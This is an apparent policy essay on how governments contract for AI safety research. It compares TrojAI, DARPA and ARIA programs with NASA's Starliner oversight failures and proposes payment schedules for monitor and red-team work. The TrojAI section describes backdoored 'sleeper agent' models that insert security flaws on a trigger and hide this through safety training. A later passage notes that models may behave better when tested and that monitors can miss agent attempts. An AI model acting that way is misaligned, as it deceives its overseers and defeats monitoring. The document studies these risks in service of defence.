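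Few results are public so far. The August 2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, 15 active and 7 closed, without describing what they found. Together, they are supposed to produce one "dissertation-length definition" of the new modelling languages. One application team, working on medicine supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes.

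The blue teams were due to start on 1 September. In November, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still said ARIA would announce the successful applicants "in the coming months". A further round closed on 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice.

### TrojAI and hidden triggers

The US program TrojAI had a much narrower target: trojans, or backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. AFCEA gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. An attacker could alter it to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian, and it would still behave normally in tests without the patch.

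IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, announced TrojAI in 2019 and started work in 2020. Its goal was software that could "quickly, accurately, and robustly detect Trojans" in an AI model before anyone used it (IARPA, 2024). Four lead contractors built detectors, which were judged by how accurately they separated sabotaged models from clean ones.

The evaluation was unusually good. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) explains that contractors submitted their software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran it on models the contractors had never seen. The scores went on a public leaderboard. According to IARPA, the test team also studied the conditions under which detectors worked after each round ended.

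IARPA could change TrojAI's tests while keeping the program's goal. The test rounds began with image classifiers in 2020 and moved on to text, object detection, malware and game-like environments. Meta released its LLaMA language models to researchers in February 2023, and by April 2024 TrojAI had a round for large language models.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report, describe two main ways to find a trojan:

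- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the tester has similar models for comparison.
- Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that sets off the bad behavior. It takes far more computing, but it was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) presents a weight-analysis method that needs no knowledge of the trigger. Such methods suit a competition because the organizers can supply many comparable models. An agency that downloads one unfamiliar model may have nothing to compare it with, so a high competition score could overstate how well the method would protect the agency.

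The final report acknowledges what the program didn't achieve. Detectors that worked for images often failed for language. Nobody found a reliable way to remove a trojan completely without damaging the model. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea rather than a fixed phrase.

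Later research made the problem look even harder. Reese and colleagues describe "sleeper agents", language models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior, and one kind of safety training sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

TrojAI fell short of its stated goal on the models that matter most today. It still informed decisions by showing organizations that they should not rely on a scanner alone, and should also check where a model came from and monitor how it behaves in use. The program also found that ordinary training can on its own produce weaknesses like those an attacker would plant, for example when a model learns to associate cows with grass. It left public datasets for other researchers.

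As evidence of impact, the program manager told AFCEA that the teams had produced just over 150 publications. That is a lot of research, but the count doesn't measure how many sabotaged models anyone has caught.

### Explanation and robustness at DARPA

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to produce AI that users could understand and trust to the right degree. Contractors tested their systems on people, measuring users' satisfaction, understanding of the system and task performance. The Naval Research Laboratory was the government's evaluator.

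In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues, who included program managers and an evaluator, reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations helped only when the task was hard enough, and they helped most when the AI was wrong. No single method of explanation worked for everyone, and explanations could make performance worse by giving users too much to think about.

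User satisfaction is an awkward measure because people can like an explanation that misrepresents how the system reached its answer. A milestone based on it would be much easier to pass now than in 2017, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation for almost anything. XAI produced a collection of open-source tools and a better understanding of how to test explanations on people.

Under GARD, which DARPA announced in 2019, contractors developed defenses against inputs designed to fool a model, such as a printed patch that stops a camera system from recognizing an object. A separate group that included MITRE, IBM and Two Six Technologies built tools to attack those defenses under realistic conditions. In 2024 DARPA passed GARD's results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

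A transfer like that is better evidence of usefulness than a final report, but it doesn't show that military systems became harder to fool. Many attackers now type instructions to a language model, and a defense against printed patches does little to stop them.

DARPA's newer programs address some of these unfinished questions. SABER, launched in 2025, aims to build a red team that attacks military AI under field conditions, where laboratory attacks may not work. AI Quantified looks for mathematical ways to predict what an AI system can do and when it will fail. CLARA, which DARPA opened to proposals in 2026, combines machine learning with automated reasoning so that people can check how a system reached its conclusion. It is too early to judge these programs by what users do with the results.

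### The Alignment Project's grants

Britain's AISI used looser terms for its Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private partners. The project offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing credits, for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as people intend. Nobody could write a convincing pass-or-fail test for much of this research.

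AISI's launch announcement doesn't tie payment to a research result. The institute is part of a government department, and under the British government's model grant agreement, the funder pays for eligible spending. Recipients must report on their work and account for the money, and the funder can withhold payment if progress is unsatisfactory. On terms like these, a researcher would be paid the same for showing that a promising idea fails as for showing that it works.

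The grants therefore suit open-ended questions better than ARIA's milestones do. Somebody still has to judge what counts as unsatisfactory, just as somebody has to judge what counts as "all the necessary effort" under DARPA's rule.

### What the programs delivered

The public record documents the programs' activities much better than their effect on risk. ARIA's page doesn't show whether its seven closed projects met their aims or stopped early. The £18 million competition never produced a final set of milestones, so nobody can check how well they would have worked. The published results of the American programs come mostly from the agencies and their contractors, and laboratory scores don't measure how many failures or attacks the work prevented.

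| Program | Delivered or completed | Evidence of reduced risk | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI: £18 million award | Nothing, because ARIA stopped the selection | None | Whether a dedicated team would have added much to general AI progress |
| Safeguarded AI: tools and applications | Seven closed theory projects; early supply-chain models | None published so far | What the closed projects found, and how the new software will withstand attack |
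| TrojAI | Detectors, public datasets and repeated tests on hidden models | Good detection in some tests; better-informed decisions about safeguards | How the detectors would do against a real attacker's model |
| XAI | User studies and open-source tools | Some users did better on some tasks | Whether the explanations prevented serious mistakes in real use |
| GARD | Defenses and testing tools, passed to a Pentagon office | Indirect: the tools can expose weaknesses | Whether systems in service became harder to fool |
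| Alignment Project | Research grants | Too early to tell | Whether the findings will change how developers build or release AI |

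## A safety requirement under fixed-price milestones

Most public AI safety programs are too young, or their effects too hard to measure, to tell whether their contracts reduced risk. NASA's Commercial Crew Program is older, and its failures are easier to see. In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing, for $4.2 billion, and SpaceX, for $2.6 billion, to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Each company had to build a spacecraft that NASA would certify as safe for people. SpaceX earned certification in 2020. Boeing still hasn't, and the two astronauts on its only crewed flight had to come home in a SpaceX capsule.

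### What NASA meant by safe

NASA owned and controlled its earlier crewed spacecraft. Under these contracts, the companies own the vehicles and NASA buys flights, but NASA still sets the safety requirements. *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019), an audit by the agency's inspector general, describes these requirements. For example, the chance of losing the crew on a 210-day mission must be no more than 1 in 270, and a system that the crew's survival depends on shouldn't have a single point of failure, meaning one fault that is enough to cause a disaster.

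A company that can't meet a requirement may ask for an exception, called a variance, if it explains why and assesses the risk. NASA granted Boeing one for the system that separates the capsule from its rocket. That system has no backup, but NASA concluded that Boeing had chosen the best design for the job.

Nobody can confirm the 1-in-270 figure by flying. NASA would need 808 flights without a loss to be 95% confident in it, by the same rule that gave 299 trials for a limit of 1 in 100. SpaceX had safely flown 12 regular crewed missions by June 2026, and that record alone is compatible with a loss rate as high as 22%. NASA therefore relies on analysis and on tests of the parts, and it has reason to be wary of both. Its risk estimates for the Space Shuttle were often far too low, because engineers can't identify many hazards during design.

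Certification has four main stages:

1. The company submits written evidence that it has met each requirement, based on a test, an inspection, an analysis or a demonstration. NASA's staff review every item. SpaceX needed 617 of these approvals and Boeing 827.
2. A design certification review records which hardware, software and procedures the certification will cover, and under what conditions.
3. A readiness review decides whether the spacecraft can make a test flight with astronauts aboard.
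4. After that flight, NASA holds a final certification review, and regular missions can begin.

The first astronauts fly before NASA certifies the spacecraft. Refusing certification afterwards can't protect them, so their safety depends on the readiness review. An agency that tests a log monitor on a working AI agent takes a similar but smaller risk.

Boeing and SpaceX both offered an uncrewed test flight in their proposals, though NASA didn't require one. Boeing's first, in December 2019, exposed serious software problems, and NASA responded by planning extra software audits and placing its own staff with Boeing's software team. The worst failures on Boeing's crewed flight in 2024 were in the propulsion system.

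### What NASA paid for before certification

NASA paid the companies at milestones such as readiness reviews, launches and successful missions. Up to 75% of each regular mission's price was due before launch. To limit its losses if a spacecraft never worked, NASA wrote into both contracts that it wouldn't start paying for later missions until the company passed the design certification review. The inspector general had criticized NASA in 2013 for paying large sums to cargo carriers that hadn't yet shown they could deliver.

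That restriction was weaker than it sounds. The review comes before the crewed test flight, so a company could pass the review and start collecting money for its third mission without being certified. In 2018 NASA waived even this condition for Boeing's third mission. Payments began that November, and nearly eight years later Boeing had not yet flown its first mission.

The fixed price also proved negotiable. In 2016 NASA worried about an 18-month gap in flights to the station, caused partly by Boeing's 13-month delay in reaching the design review. It agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million above the contract's prices for four missions, mostly so that Boeing would need less time to prepare each one. Senior program officials believed that Boeing couldn't afford to stay in the program otherwise. NASA depended on Boeing because it had decided that it needed two suppliers and had only two. NASA never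 asked SpaceX for an offer, although SpaceX had already committed in its contract to faster preparation than Boeing.

The inspector general's own pages disagree about how much of this money the 2019 audit questioned. NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a press release about the June 2026 audit, gives $43 million. NASA OIG's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy* gives $187 million. The text of the 2019 audit settles the matter, because the smaller figure is one part of the larger one:

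| Audit | Amount questioned | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $144 million | NASA bought faster preparation for the fifth and sixth missions, which its own schedule analysis didn't justify |
| 2019 | $43 million | NASA began paying for the third mission a year too early, which wasted much of the faster preparation it had bought |
| 2026 | $127.9 million | NASA authorized further Boeing missions that may never fly |

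The press release may have singled out the $43 million because that money, like the $127.9 million, went to Boeing too soon.

### Two outcomes

| | SpaceX | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Contract in 2014 | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Original date for a certified spacecraft | 2017 | 2017 |
| Estimated price per seat in 2019 | $55 million | $90 million |
| Certification | 2020 | None by September 2026 |
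| Crewed flights for NASA by June 2026 | 12 regular missions | One test flight |

Boeing's Starliner took off with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on June 5, 2024, for a test of about ten days. As it approached the space station, five thrusters failed and it temporarily lost full control of its movement. Helium was also leaking from the propulsion system. The astronauts managed to dock, but NASA sent the capsule home empty in September, and another thruster failed on the way down. Wilmore and Williams returned with SpaceX after 286 days. Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) reports that the system that fires the rockets to bring Starliner out of orbit lacked the redundancy NASA's rules demanded. The requirement was right, but NASA allowed the astronauts to fly in a spacecraft that didn't meet it.

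### What the investigators found

In February 2026 NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious category, and published an independent team's investigation of it. The team blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, mistakes by leaders and a damaged culture. According to passages quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), the errors went back to the program's start and included errors in contract management, "oversight posture" and "technical rigor".

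NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let its wish for two providers influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during the Starliner flight and just after it. The Space Review reports that witnesses told investigators the program's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched". Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* describes people berating safety engineers and ignoring dissent.

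The inspector general's audit followed in June and concluded that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because the company had long experience in space and was using components that had flown before. NASA accepted unrealistic launch schedules. It also didn't use its limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight-simulator training, so it never fully analyzed the failures that occurred in simulation. According to *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026), the auditors thought these data would probably have helped protect the crew.

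NASA took 21 months to classify Starliner's crewed flight test as a Type A mishap. A mishap is Type A if somebody dies or the damage exceeds $2 million, and SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* quotes Isaacman as saying that this one exceeded the limit "by a factor of 100". The auditors blamed the delay on ambiguous reporting rules, while Isaacman blamed it on concern for the program's reputation. Both are probably right, since officials who don't want to apply a rule can easily find an ambiguity in it. A numerical threshold in a safety contract would also depend on officials' willingness to apply it.

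NASA accepted all six of the audit's recommendations. One, which Zimmerman quotes in *NASA's IG*, was to defer payments to Boeing for the third regular mission's milestones until certification. According to the recommendation, the contract already allowed NASA to do this.

Three months later, NASA announced that it would use its options for a fifth and sixth Starliner flight, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026). The capsule was due to fly next without a crew, in December 2026 or January 2027, and astronauts won't fly in it again until 2028. Ordering a flight doesn't oblige NASA to start paying for it, so the plan may be consistent with the audit. NASA also has a good reason to want Starliner, because SpaceX intends to retire its current capsule and NASA will need a way to reach commercial stations in the 2030s. But the same wish for a second provider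 led NASA to overpay in 2016 and distorted its judgment in 2024.

### Separating the contract, the contractor and the oversight

Both companies had the same type of contract, so the contract type can't explain by itself why only one succeeded. It may still have affected both companies, but we can't detect a shared effect by comparing them with each other, and NASA didn't hire a third company on a cost-reimbursement contract for comparison.

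The 2019 audit gives some evidence that fixed prices affected both companies in similar ways. Under a fixed price, a company pays for any extra test unless NASA adds money, as it did when it wanted more parachute tests from both companies. A 2018 review by the program found that both kept their workforces lean and were reluctant to change their designs. Both also postponed some work planned for their uncrewed test flights. SpaceX left upgrades to its life support and propulsion for the first flight with astronauts, and Boeing planned to do the same with its full escape system. This is roughly what Hart and colleagues' model of cost-cutting contractors predicts.

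The contracts controlled the government's costs well. By 2019 the program was almost three years late, yet the total price had risen by no more than 5%. Boeing has since absorbed most of an overrun of more than $2 billion. Under cost-reimbursement contracts, taxpayers would have paid for those delays.

The contractors differed in ways that nobody could fully see in 2014. SpaceX's capsule was an updated version of one that had carried cargo to the station for years, whereas Boeing's Starliner was new. Even so, the auditors expected more delays from both companies, and an official who read the audit in November 2019 would have struggled to guess which one NASA would certify within about a year. SpaceX had destroyed a capsule that April in a ground test of its escape engines, and its parachutes had failed in a drop test the same month. Boeing had had fuel leaks and a fire while testing its own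 escape engines.

Thin staffing weakened NASA's oversight of both companies. The program had about 360 staff, only slightly more than NASA had planned for certifying a single contractor. NASA had hoped to review the two companies' evidence at different times, but their delays made the reviews overlap. The other problems (overconfidence, unused simulator data and pressure to launch) all concerned Boeing.

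Boeing's engineering is the most likely reason Starliner wasn't ready, but it doesn't explain why NASA put two people in it. Isaacman accepted much of the responsibility for that decision: "we managed the contract. We accepted the vehicle." SpaceX's success under similarly light supervision is somewhat reassuring, but a system offers little protection if it works only when the contractor is good.

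The problem extends beyond Boeing. In March 2026 the inspector general reviewed NASA's fixed-price contracts for lunar landers, one of them with SpaceX. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that the auditors praised NASA's management of the contracts but found that the agency wasn't following its own principle of testing a spacecraft as it will fly. Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* reports a broader concern from NASA's safety advisory panel, which thinks the move toward buying services from companies has exposed weaknesses in safety assurance and risk management. This evidence covers only two contractors and one agency, so it can't establish how much of the failure each cause explains. But the evidence against NASA's supervision is much stronger than the evidence against fixed prices.

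Hiring two companies was still a good decision. If NASA had hired only one in 2014, it might well have picked Boeing for its experience and been left with no American spacecraft for its astronauts. The trouble came when NASA treated the second supplier as indispensable. An agency that funds two teams to build log monitors should expect the same temptation once one of them falls behind.

### How far the case applies to AI safety

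Spacecraft engineers have advantages that most AI safety researchers lack. NASA based its requirements on decades of experience with earlier crewed vehicles, and could say in advance which systems needed a backup. An official writing a contract for AI agents has no comparable record. Engineers can also run a thruster until it fails and then take it apart. They traced some of Starliner's thruster failures to Teflon parts that had bulged inside the valves and restricted the flow of propellant. Nobody can yet examine an AI model's bad decision as precisely. Unlike a thruster, a model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

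Failures are also more obvious in spaceflight than in AI monitoring. Everyone involved knew within hours that Starliner's thrusters had a problem. A log monitor that misses the most dangerous attempts could run for years without anyone finding out, and there would be no mishap for an inspector general to investigate.

NASA was also buying something for its own use, so it could refuse to put astronauts on board. An agency that pays for research on a company's AI model usually can't stop the company from releasing the model.

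These differences mostly make the AI official's job harder. NASA had clear standards, physical tests, hundreds of specialists and the power to refuse approval, and it still launched a crew in a spacecraft that did not meet its rules. Better acceptance criteria would not have been enough, because the contract already included one of the criteria that mattered.

In another way, AI safety research is more forgiving, because a monitor that fails its test in month six has usually put nobody in danger. The agency can pay for the test, read the bad result and try something else.

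## Protecting the work that cannot be verified

If a contractor neglects the search for unknown dangers, there may be no sign of it, whereas a failed test at least gives the agency a result to read. An official can protect the search by reserving money and people for it, making neglect easier to notice, and leaving part of the price for someone to decide later.

### Reserving money and people

Suppose a £10 million contract to make an agency's AI agents safer reserves £3.5 million for open-ended searching. The agency pays this money monthly whatever the contractor finds, so the contractor loses no income by following an odd lead.

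Money alone doesn't protect the search, because the monitor team will want the same researchers when its test is two weeks away. The contractor may also have planned to spend £1 million of its own on similar research, and can now spend that money on something else. The official can ask how much it spent on such research in earlier years and require it to keep spending at least that much. The search team's log is a better guide than its accounts to whether the search is happening. If the log after a year contains only ideas from the original proposal, the money is probably paying for ordinary planned work.

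The contract can also reserve staff time and computing power for the search. It might require four named researchers to spend at least 150 days a year each on it, and set aside 100,000 processor-hours that the monitor team can't use. Timesheets and usage records make this fairly easy to verify. GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009) criticizes a similar term in a call-center contract, which based part of the contractor's fee on adequate staffing rather than on results. The criticism was fair because a call center's results are easy to count. Nobody can count the dangers a search missed, so paying for time is a reasonable second best.

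The 150 days on a timesheet could be made up of tired hours at the end of every afternoon. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers find it easier to ban an activity than to ration it. Many offices forbid personal phone calls, for example, but none limits them to 2% of the working day. Similarly, a rule barring the four researchers from working on the monitor is easier to enforce than one requiring 150 days. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, such bans become more useful as performance gets harder to measure, because the employer can't rely on pay to hold people's attention. The official could also ban outside consulting, though some good researchers would then refuse the job.

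A contractor can also use up its processor-hours on pointless experiments. An hour's conversation with each researcher every few months, without the director in the room, will probably reveal more than the usage records.

### Separate teams

Holmstrom and Milgrom also modeled how to divide tasks between two identical workers when some tasks are harder to monitor than others. In their model, one worker should do all the easily monitored tasks and the other should do the rest, with no task shared. The employer can then tie the first worker's pay closely to results without drawing effort away from the hard-to-monitor tasks, because that worker does none of them. If the workers shared a task, random error in measuring it would affect both workers' pay.

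For the £10 million contract, this means the monitor team's income depends partly on tests, while the search team has fixed salaries, its own manager and no share of the monitor team's bonus. The arrangement is working if the search team keeps all its people in the month before a monitor test, instead of the director borrowing some of them until the deadline.

Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that some tasks can't be separated, such as speed and care in piecework. The same is true of building the monitor, because only the monitor team can make its code readable or admit to a weakness that the test doesn't cover. Using separate teams therefore protects the search but not the quality of the monitor. Separate teams also learn less from each other, so the contract should require the monitor team to pass on every attempt it failed to catch.

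Small nonprofits may not need the separation. In Balmaceda's *Job Design and Incentives* (2011), firms narrow people's jobs to stop them from favoring the tasks that pay best, but they have less reason to do so when workers are morally motivated. Balmaceda also finds, in contrast to Holmstrom and Milgrom, that firms have less reason to narrow jobs when tasks are close substitutes. Because theorists disagree, managers can sometimes rely on their own judgment. Six committed researchers on a fixed fee can probably stay together, while a large contractor should split its researchers up if millions in payment depend on a test.

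### Access, and rewards for bad news

The agency can also reserve the right to read complete logs, run the contractor's models and talk to its staff. This access may let a program manager see whether the team is thinking about the problem, though it doesn't make the search verifiable in court. NASA had a right to some of Boeing's simulator data and didn't use it, so the schedule should set the dates of visits and name who will go.

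The access is worth having if visits turn up problems that the written reports left out. If no visit does, the reports may be unusually candid, or the staff may have learned what to show visitors. Visitors can guard against such staging by waiting until they arrive to choose which days' logs to read. When the contractor is studying another company's model, the agency needs that company's written consent before signing the contract, because the contractor can't grant access to a model it doesn't control.

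Promising to pay for a test whatever the result is not enough to ensure that teams report negative results. A team that realizes in month four that its method is hopeless may still keep quiet if admitting it means returning £100,000 of unspent money and laying somebody off. The contract could let the team move that money into the reserved search once another team has confirmed the failure, so that the team doesn't lose the money by reporting it.

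A cash reward for each negative result would be riskier. If the agency paid £20,000 for each one, a contractor could earn money by trying methods that nobody expected to work and truthfully reporting that they didn't. The agency should reward negative results only for methods that it approved beforehand and thought had a real chance of working. A negative result is useful when it comes well before the deadline and persuades other teams to stop relying on the method.

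### Promises that no court could enforce

The agency could promise a bonus for an imaginative search, which a program manager may recognize but no judge could verify. Economists call such an informal agreement a relational contract. Both sides keep to it because their future dealings are worth more to them than what they could gain by breaking it now.

Such agreements are common even alongside very long formal contracts. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) mention a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and its main union that still had important gaps, which informal agreements filled. Their earlier working paper on bonuses (1993) describes Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment maker famous for paying by the piece, where half of a worker's pay in a typical year came from a bonus based on managers' opinions of qualities such as cooperation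 and innovation.

How large a promise can an agency credibly make? Suppose its reputation for fairness brings it better work worth *G* a year, after paying the bonuses. It discounts the future at a rate *r*, and each year there is a chance *h* that the relationship ends for some unrelated reason. If breaking a promise would destroy the reputation, the largest bonus the agency would willingly pay is

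*G*(1 − *h*)/(*r* + *h*).

If *G* is £50,000, *r* is 10% and there is no chance of an unrelated ending (*h* = 0), the limit is £500,000, so contractors can believe a promise of £200,000. If *h* is one third, the limit falls to about £77,000, so they shouldn't believe it.

Better measurement can weaken these promises. Suppose a new test lets the agency do almost as well without relying on trust, so that *G* falls to £15,000. Even with *h* at zero, the limit is then £150,000, and the £200,000 promise is no longer credible. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) proved that a sufficiently effective formal contract can make every informal one impossible, including some that would have worked perfectly. It also found cases where better measurement makes the relationship more valuable and the promises easier to keep. The second possibility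 seems more likely for safety work, because an agency that paid only for monitor scores would get no search, so the alternative to trust is still poor.

Ownership also affects the temptation to cheat. An agency that owns the monitor can refuse to pay the bonus and still keep the monitor, whereas a contractor that owns it can withhold it but also has a reason to spend time making it attractive to other buyers. Neither arrangement helps much with a report on unknown dangers, because the agency has already read the report when it decides whether to pay the bonus.

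### What happened with award fees

American agencies have tried discretionary payment on a very large scale. Under an award-fee contract, officials rate the contractor about every six months on hard-to-measure qualities such as management or technical ingenuity. A board recommends how much of the available fee to pay, and a senior official decides. A panel of outside experts judging a safety team's search would do a very similar job.

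GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) examined 93 of the Defense Department's award-fee and incentive-fee contracts. From these, GAO estimated that the department had paid about $8 billion in award fees with little regard to how the projects turned out. The median contractor received 90% of the fee available to it. In only 1% of rating periods did a contractor receive nothing. Four troubled projects accounted for $1.7 billion:

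| Project | Growth in development cost | Share of available fee paid to the main contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 41% | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | 47% | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | 30% | 100% |
| Missile-warning satellites (SBIRS High) | 99.5% | 74% |

The 100% figure for the Joint Strike Fighter excludes fees that the contractor had failed to earn but could still try for later. Contractors got this second chance, called rollover, on about half of award-fee contracts, covering an estimated $669 million.

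GAO also blames the department for immature technology and unrealistic plans, so rising costs don't prove that the contractors did poor work. But the ratings barely distinguished between contractors. Bad procedure doesn't explain this, since nearly all the contracts had clear rating categories and most had trained boards. GAO cites earlier research in which many board members assumed that the contractor should get the full fee unless something specific had gone wrong. The criteria also came to favor whatever officials could see. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award fee, $28 million, depended on matters such as responsiveness to officials and the quality of proposals.

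An expert panel for safety research should worry more about being too generous than about being too strict. The economists' models predict the opposite failure, in which the payer withholds money that the contractor has earned, because a company that refuses a bonus keeps the money. A government official who refuses one mostly gets an appeal and an unhappy contractor, and the money may go back to the Treasury.

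#### What the reforms changed

The Defense Department changed its rules after GAO's report. From 2007, contractors were to earn no award fee for unsatisfactory work and no more than half the fee for satisfactory work. In October 2009, federal rule-makers banned rollover across the government because, according to the notice on GovInfo, a second chance to earn a fee makes each rating matter less.

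The changes saved money where officials applied them. In 2009 GAO estimated that the department would save over $450 million by no longer routinely offering second chances, and over $68 million through clearer criteria. Other agencies were slower to change. An Energy Department office used a scoring system that allowed up to 84% of the fee for work that fell short of expectations. The Department of Homeland Security paid one contractor a minimum award even though it described the contractor's communication as egregious. It paid nothing in later periods, when the contractor didn't improve.

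GAO found that agencies generally had no way to measure the effect of award fees, so nobody knows whether the reforms also led to better work. Officials in the 2005 study did think the incentives had improved performance on an estimated 77% of contracts, often because the contractor's managers had become more attentive.

GAO's main advice was to tie fees to results. The Missile Defense Agency's Airborne Laser contractor had received 95% of its award fees while costs rose and the schedule slipped. After the agency tied the fees to results, the contractor earned none of the $73.6 million available because it didn't demonstrate the system in time. The new terms matched payment to performance, but they didn't get the laser working by the deadline.

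An official can't follow that advice for a search whose results nobody can measure. The agency could instead give the panel a fixed pool of money to divide among several search teams, and require it to pay out the whole pool. The agency then saves nothing by underpaying teams, and overpaying a mediocre team leaves less for a better one. The panel should start each team at zero and explain each decision in writing, including the most useful thing the team tried. If every team still gets roughly the same amount year after year, the panel isn't judging them. If the amounts differ, a second panel could read some of the same logs without seeing the first panel's decisions. Close agreement would suggest that the payments reflect more than personal taste, though experts can share the same blind spots.

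Panels also take time to run. NASA's *Subpart 1816.4—Incentive Contracts* advises against award fees on contracts worth less than $2 million a year, with exceptions for work that directly affects health or safety. A safety agency with many small contracts should use one panel for all of them.

### When managers and governments change

Because program managers move on so quickly, a contractor has good reason to doubt a manager's personal promise about year six. In the formula, a one-in-three chance of departure each year cut the largest credible bonus from £500,000 to £77,000.

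The agency's reputation can outlast its managers. In the model of Baker and colleagues, the worker could change every year, provided that each newcomer knows how the firm treated earlier workers, but the firm must stay the same. A public agency can provide similar continuity by publishing what its panel paid and why, and by appointing panel members to overlapping terms. A new manager then inherits a record that contractors have read.

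A contract can also promise future work. GAO cites research going back to the 1960s which found that contractors may care more about their next government contract than about extra profit on the current one. NASA lets some service contractors qualify for additional periods of work by keeping up their performance. A similar clause would suit a search team, as long as the manager who promises the extension has the money to pay for it.

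A change of government is harder to plan for. In April 2026 a US executive order made fixed-price contracts the default. It also required each agency to review its ten largest contracts that were not fixed-price and, where practicable, try to renegotiate them, according to National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026). Research contracts are exempt from the new approval rules, and so are fixed-price contracts whose award fees depend only on factors other than cost. An expert panel could therefore still award a bonus on top of a fixed price, though a later order might remove these exemptions.

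A contractor with a written agreement has some protection. PubK Group's *The Latest Product from the FAR Overhaul Is Posted, to Positive Reviews* reports that a federal court struck down the National Endowment for the Humanities' termination of over 1,400 grants. No court would restore an unwritten understanding between a program manager and a red team. The official should therefore put as much of the promise as possible into the contract: the size of the pool, the names of the panel and the rule that its decision binds the agency. A judge could then easily confirm that the panel voted to pay for a search, though still not whether the search was imaginative. Where the law allows, the agency can also pay the pool to an outside trustee when it signs the contract.

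### Withholding payment until later evidence arrives

Some neglect becomes visible only after the contract ends. To deal with this, NASA treats early ratings as provisional when a contractor is building something whose quality can't be judged until it is finished. The contractor receives at most 80% of the fee for each interim period. NASA then judges the whole job at the end and can reclaim fees it paid years earlier if, for example, a satellite fails to launch.

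Suppose the £10 million contract withholds £2 million for two years after the work ends. Neglecting the search would save the contractor £0.8 million, and the agency keeps the whole £2 million if it detects the neglect. Ignoring discounting, and treating the contractor as indifferent to risk, neglect costs the contractor an average of £2 million times the chance of detection, *d*. The withholding deters neglect only if

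2*d* > 0.8, or *d* > 40%.

The calculation assumes that officials will keep the money. The median share paid out in Defense Department award fees was 90%. If officials catch the contractor but still pay that share of the £2 million, the contractor loses only £0.2 million, which wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain.

The condition also assumes that the agency never punishes a diligent team by mistake. If a diligent team has a chance *f* of losing the money anyway, the condition becomes *d* − *f* > 40%. If a review faults 45% of neglectful teams and 10% of diligent ones, the gap is only 35 points, which is too small to deter neglect. Diligent contractors would also lose £200,000 on average and raise their prices to cover it.

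Now suppose neglect comes to light only if a real attack exploits a danger that the team should have found. If there is a 10% chance of such an attack within two years, and investigators could trace half of these attacks back to the poor search, *d* is 5%. The agency would have to withhold £16 million from a £10 million contract. If neglect leaves no trace, a careless team is no more likely to lose the money than a careful one, so no amount is large enough to deter neglect. Waiting longer helps only if new evidence is likely to appear.

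An agency can create some evidence of its own by planting flaws in the system the team is searching. Suppose it plants five, and the team loses the £2 million if it finds fewer than three. A diligent team has an 80% chance of finding each flaw, and a neglectful team has a 30% chance. If the team finds each flaw independently of the others, the neglectful team loses the money about 84% of the time and the diligent team about 6% of the time. This 78-point gap is well above 40. As with the auditing tools, though, the test covers only the kinds of flaws that evaluators think to plant.

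The two-year wait also allows a second kind of check, in which the agency stores a copy of the system and hires another team to search it later with better tools. The new team will almost certainly find something the first one missed. That alone isn't evidence of neglect, but it is if the first team claimed in its log to have run a search that should have found the problem with the tools of the time.

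Withholding is also hard on small contractors. Borrowing £2 million for two years at 8% costs about £330,000, and many nonprofits couldn't borrow it at all. The agency could pay provisionally, as NASA does, but it would then have to recover the money from an organization that may have spent it.

### A sample schedule

The schedule below is for the same £10 million contract. The work lasts three years, and the final payment comes two years after it ends. The amounts are invented, and no agency has tested this combination.

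| When | What the agency pays for | Amount | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, for 36 months | The reserved search: four named researchers who do no work on the monitor, and their own computing power | £3.5 million | The program manager, from staff and computing records and regular visits |
| Month 6 | A completed test of the first monitor on hidden attempts, with every result handed over | £1 million | The independent evaluator |
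| Month 18 | A completed test against the strongest agents then available | £1.5 million | The independent evaluator |
| Month 33 | A monitor that meets the limits for missed attempts and false alarms | £1 million | The independent evaluator |
| Months 18 and 36 | The quality of the search, including well-documented dead ends | Up to £0.5 million each time | The expert panel, which gives anything it doesn't award to other search teams |
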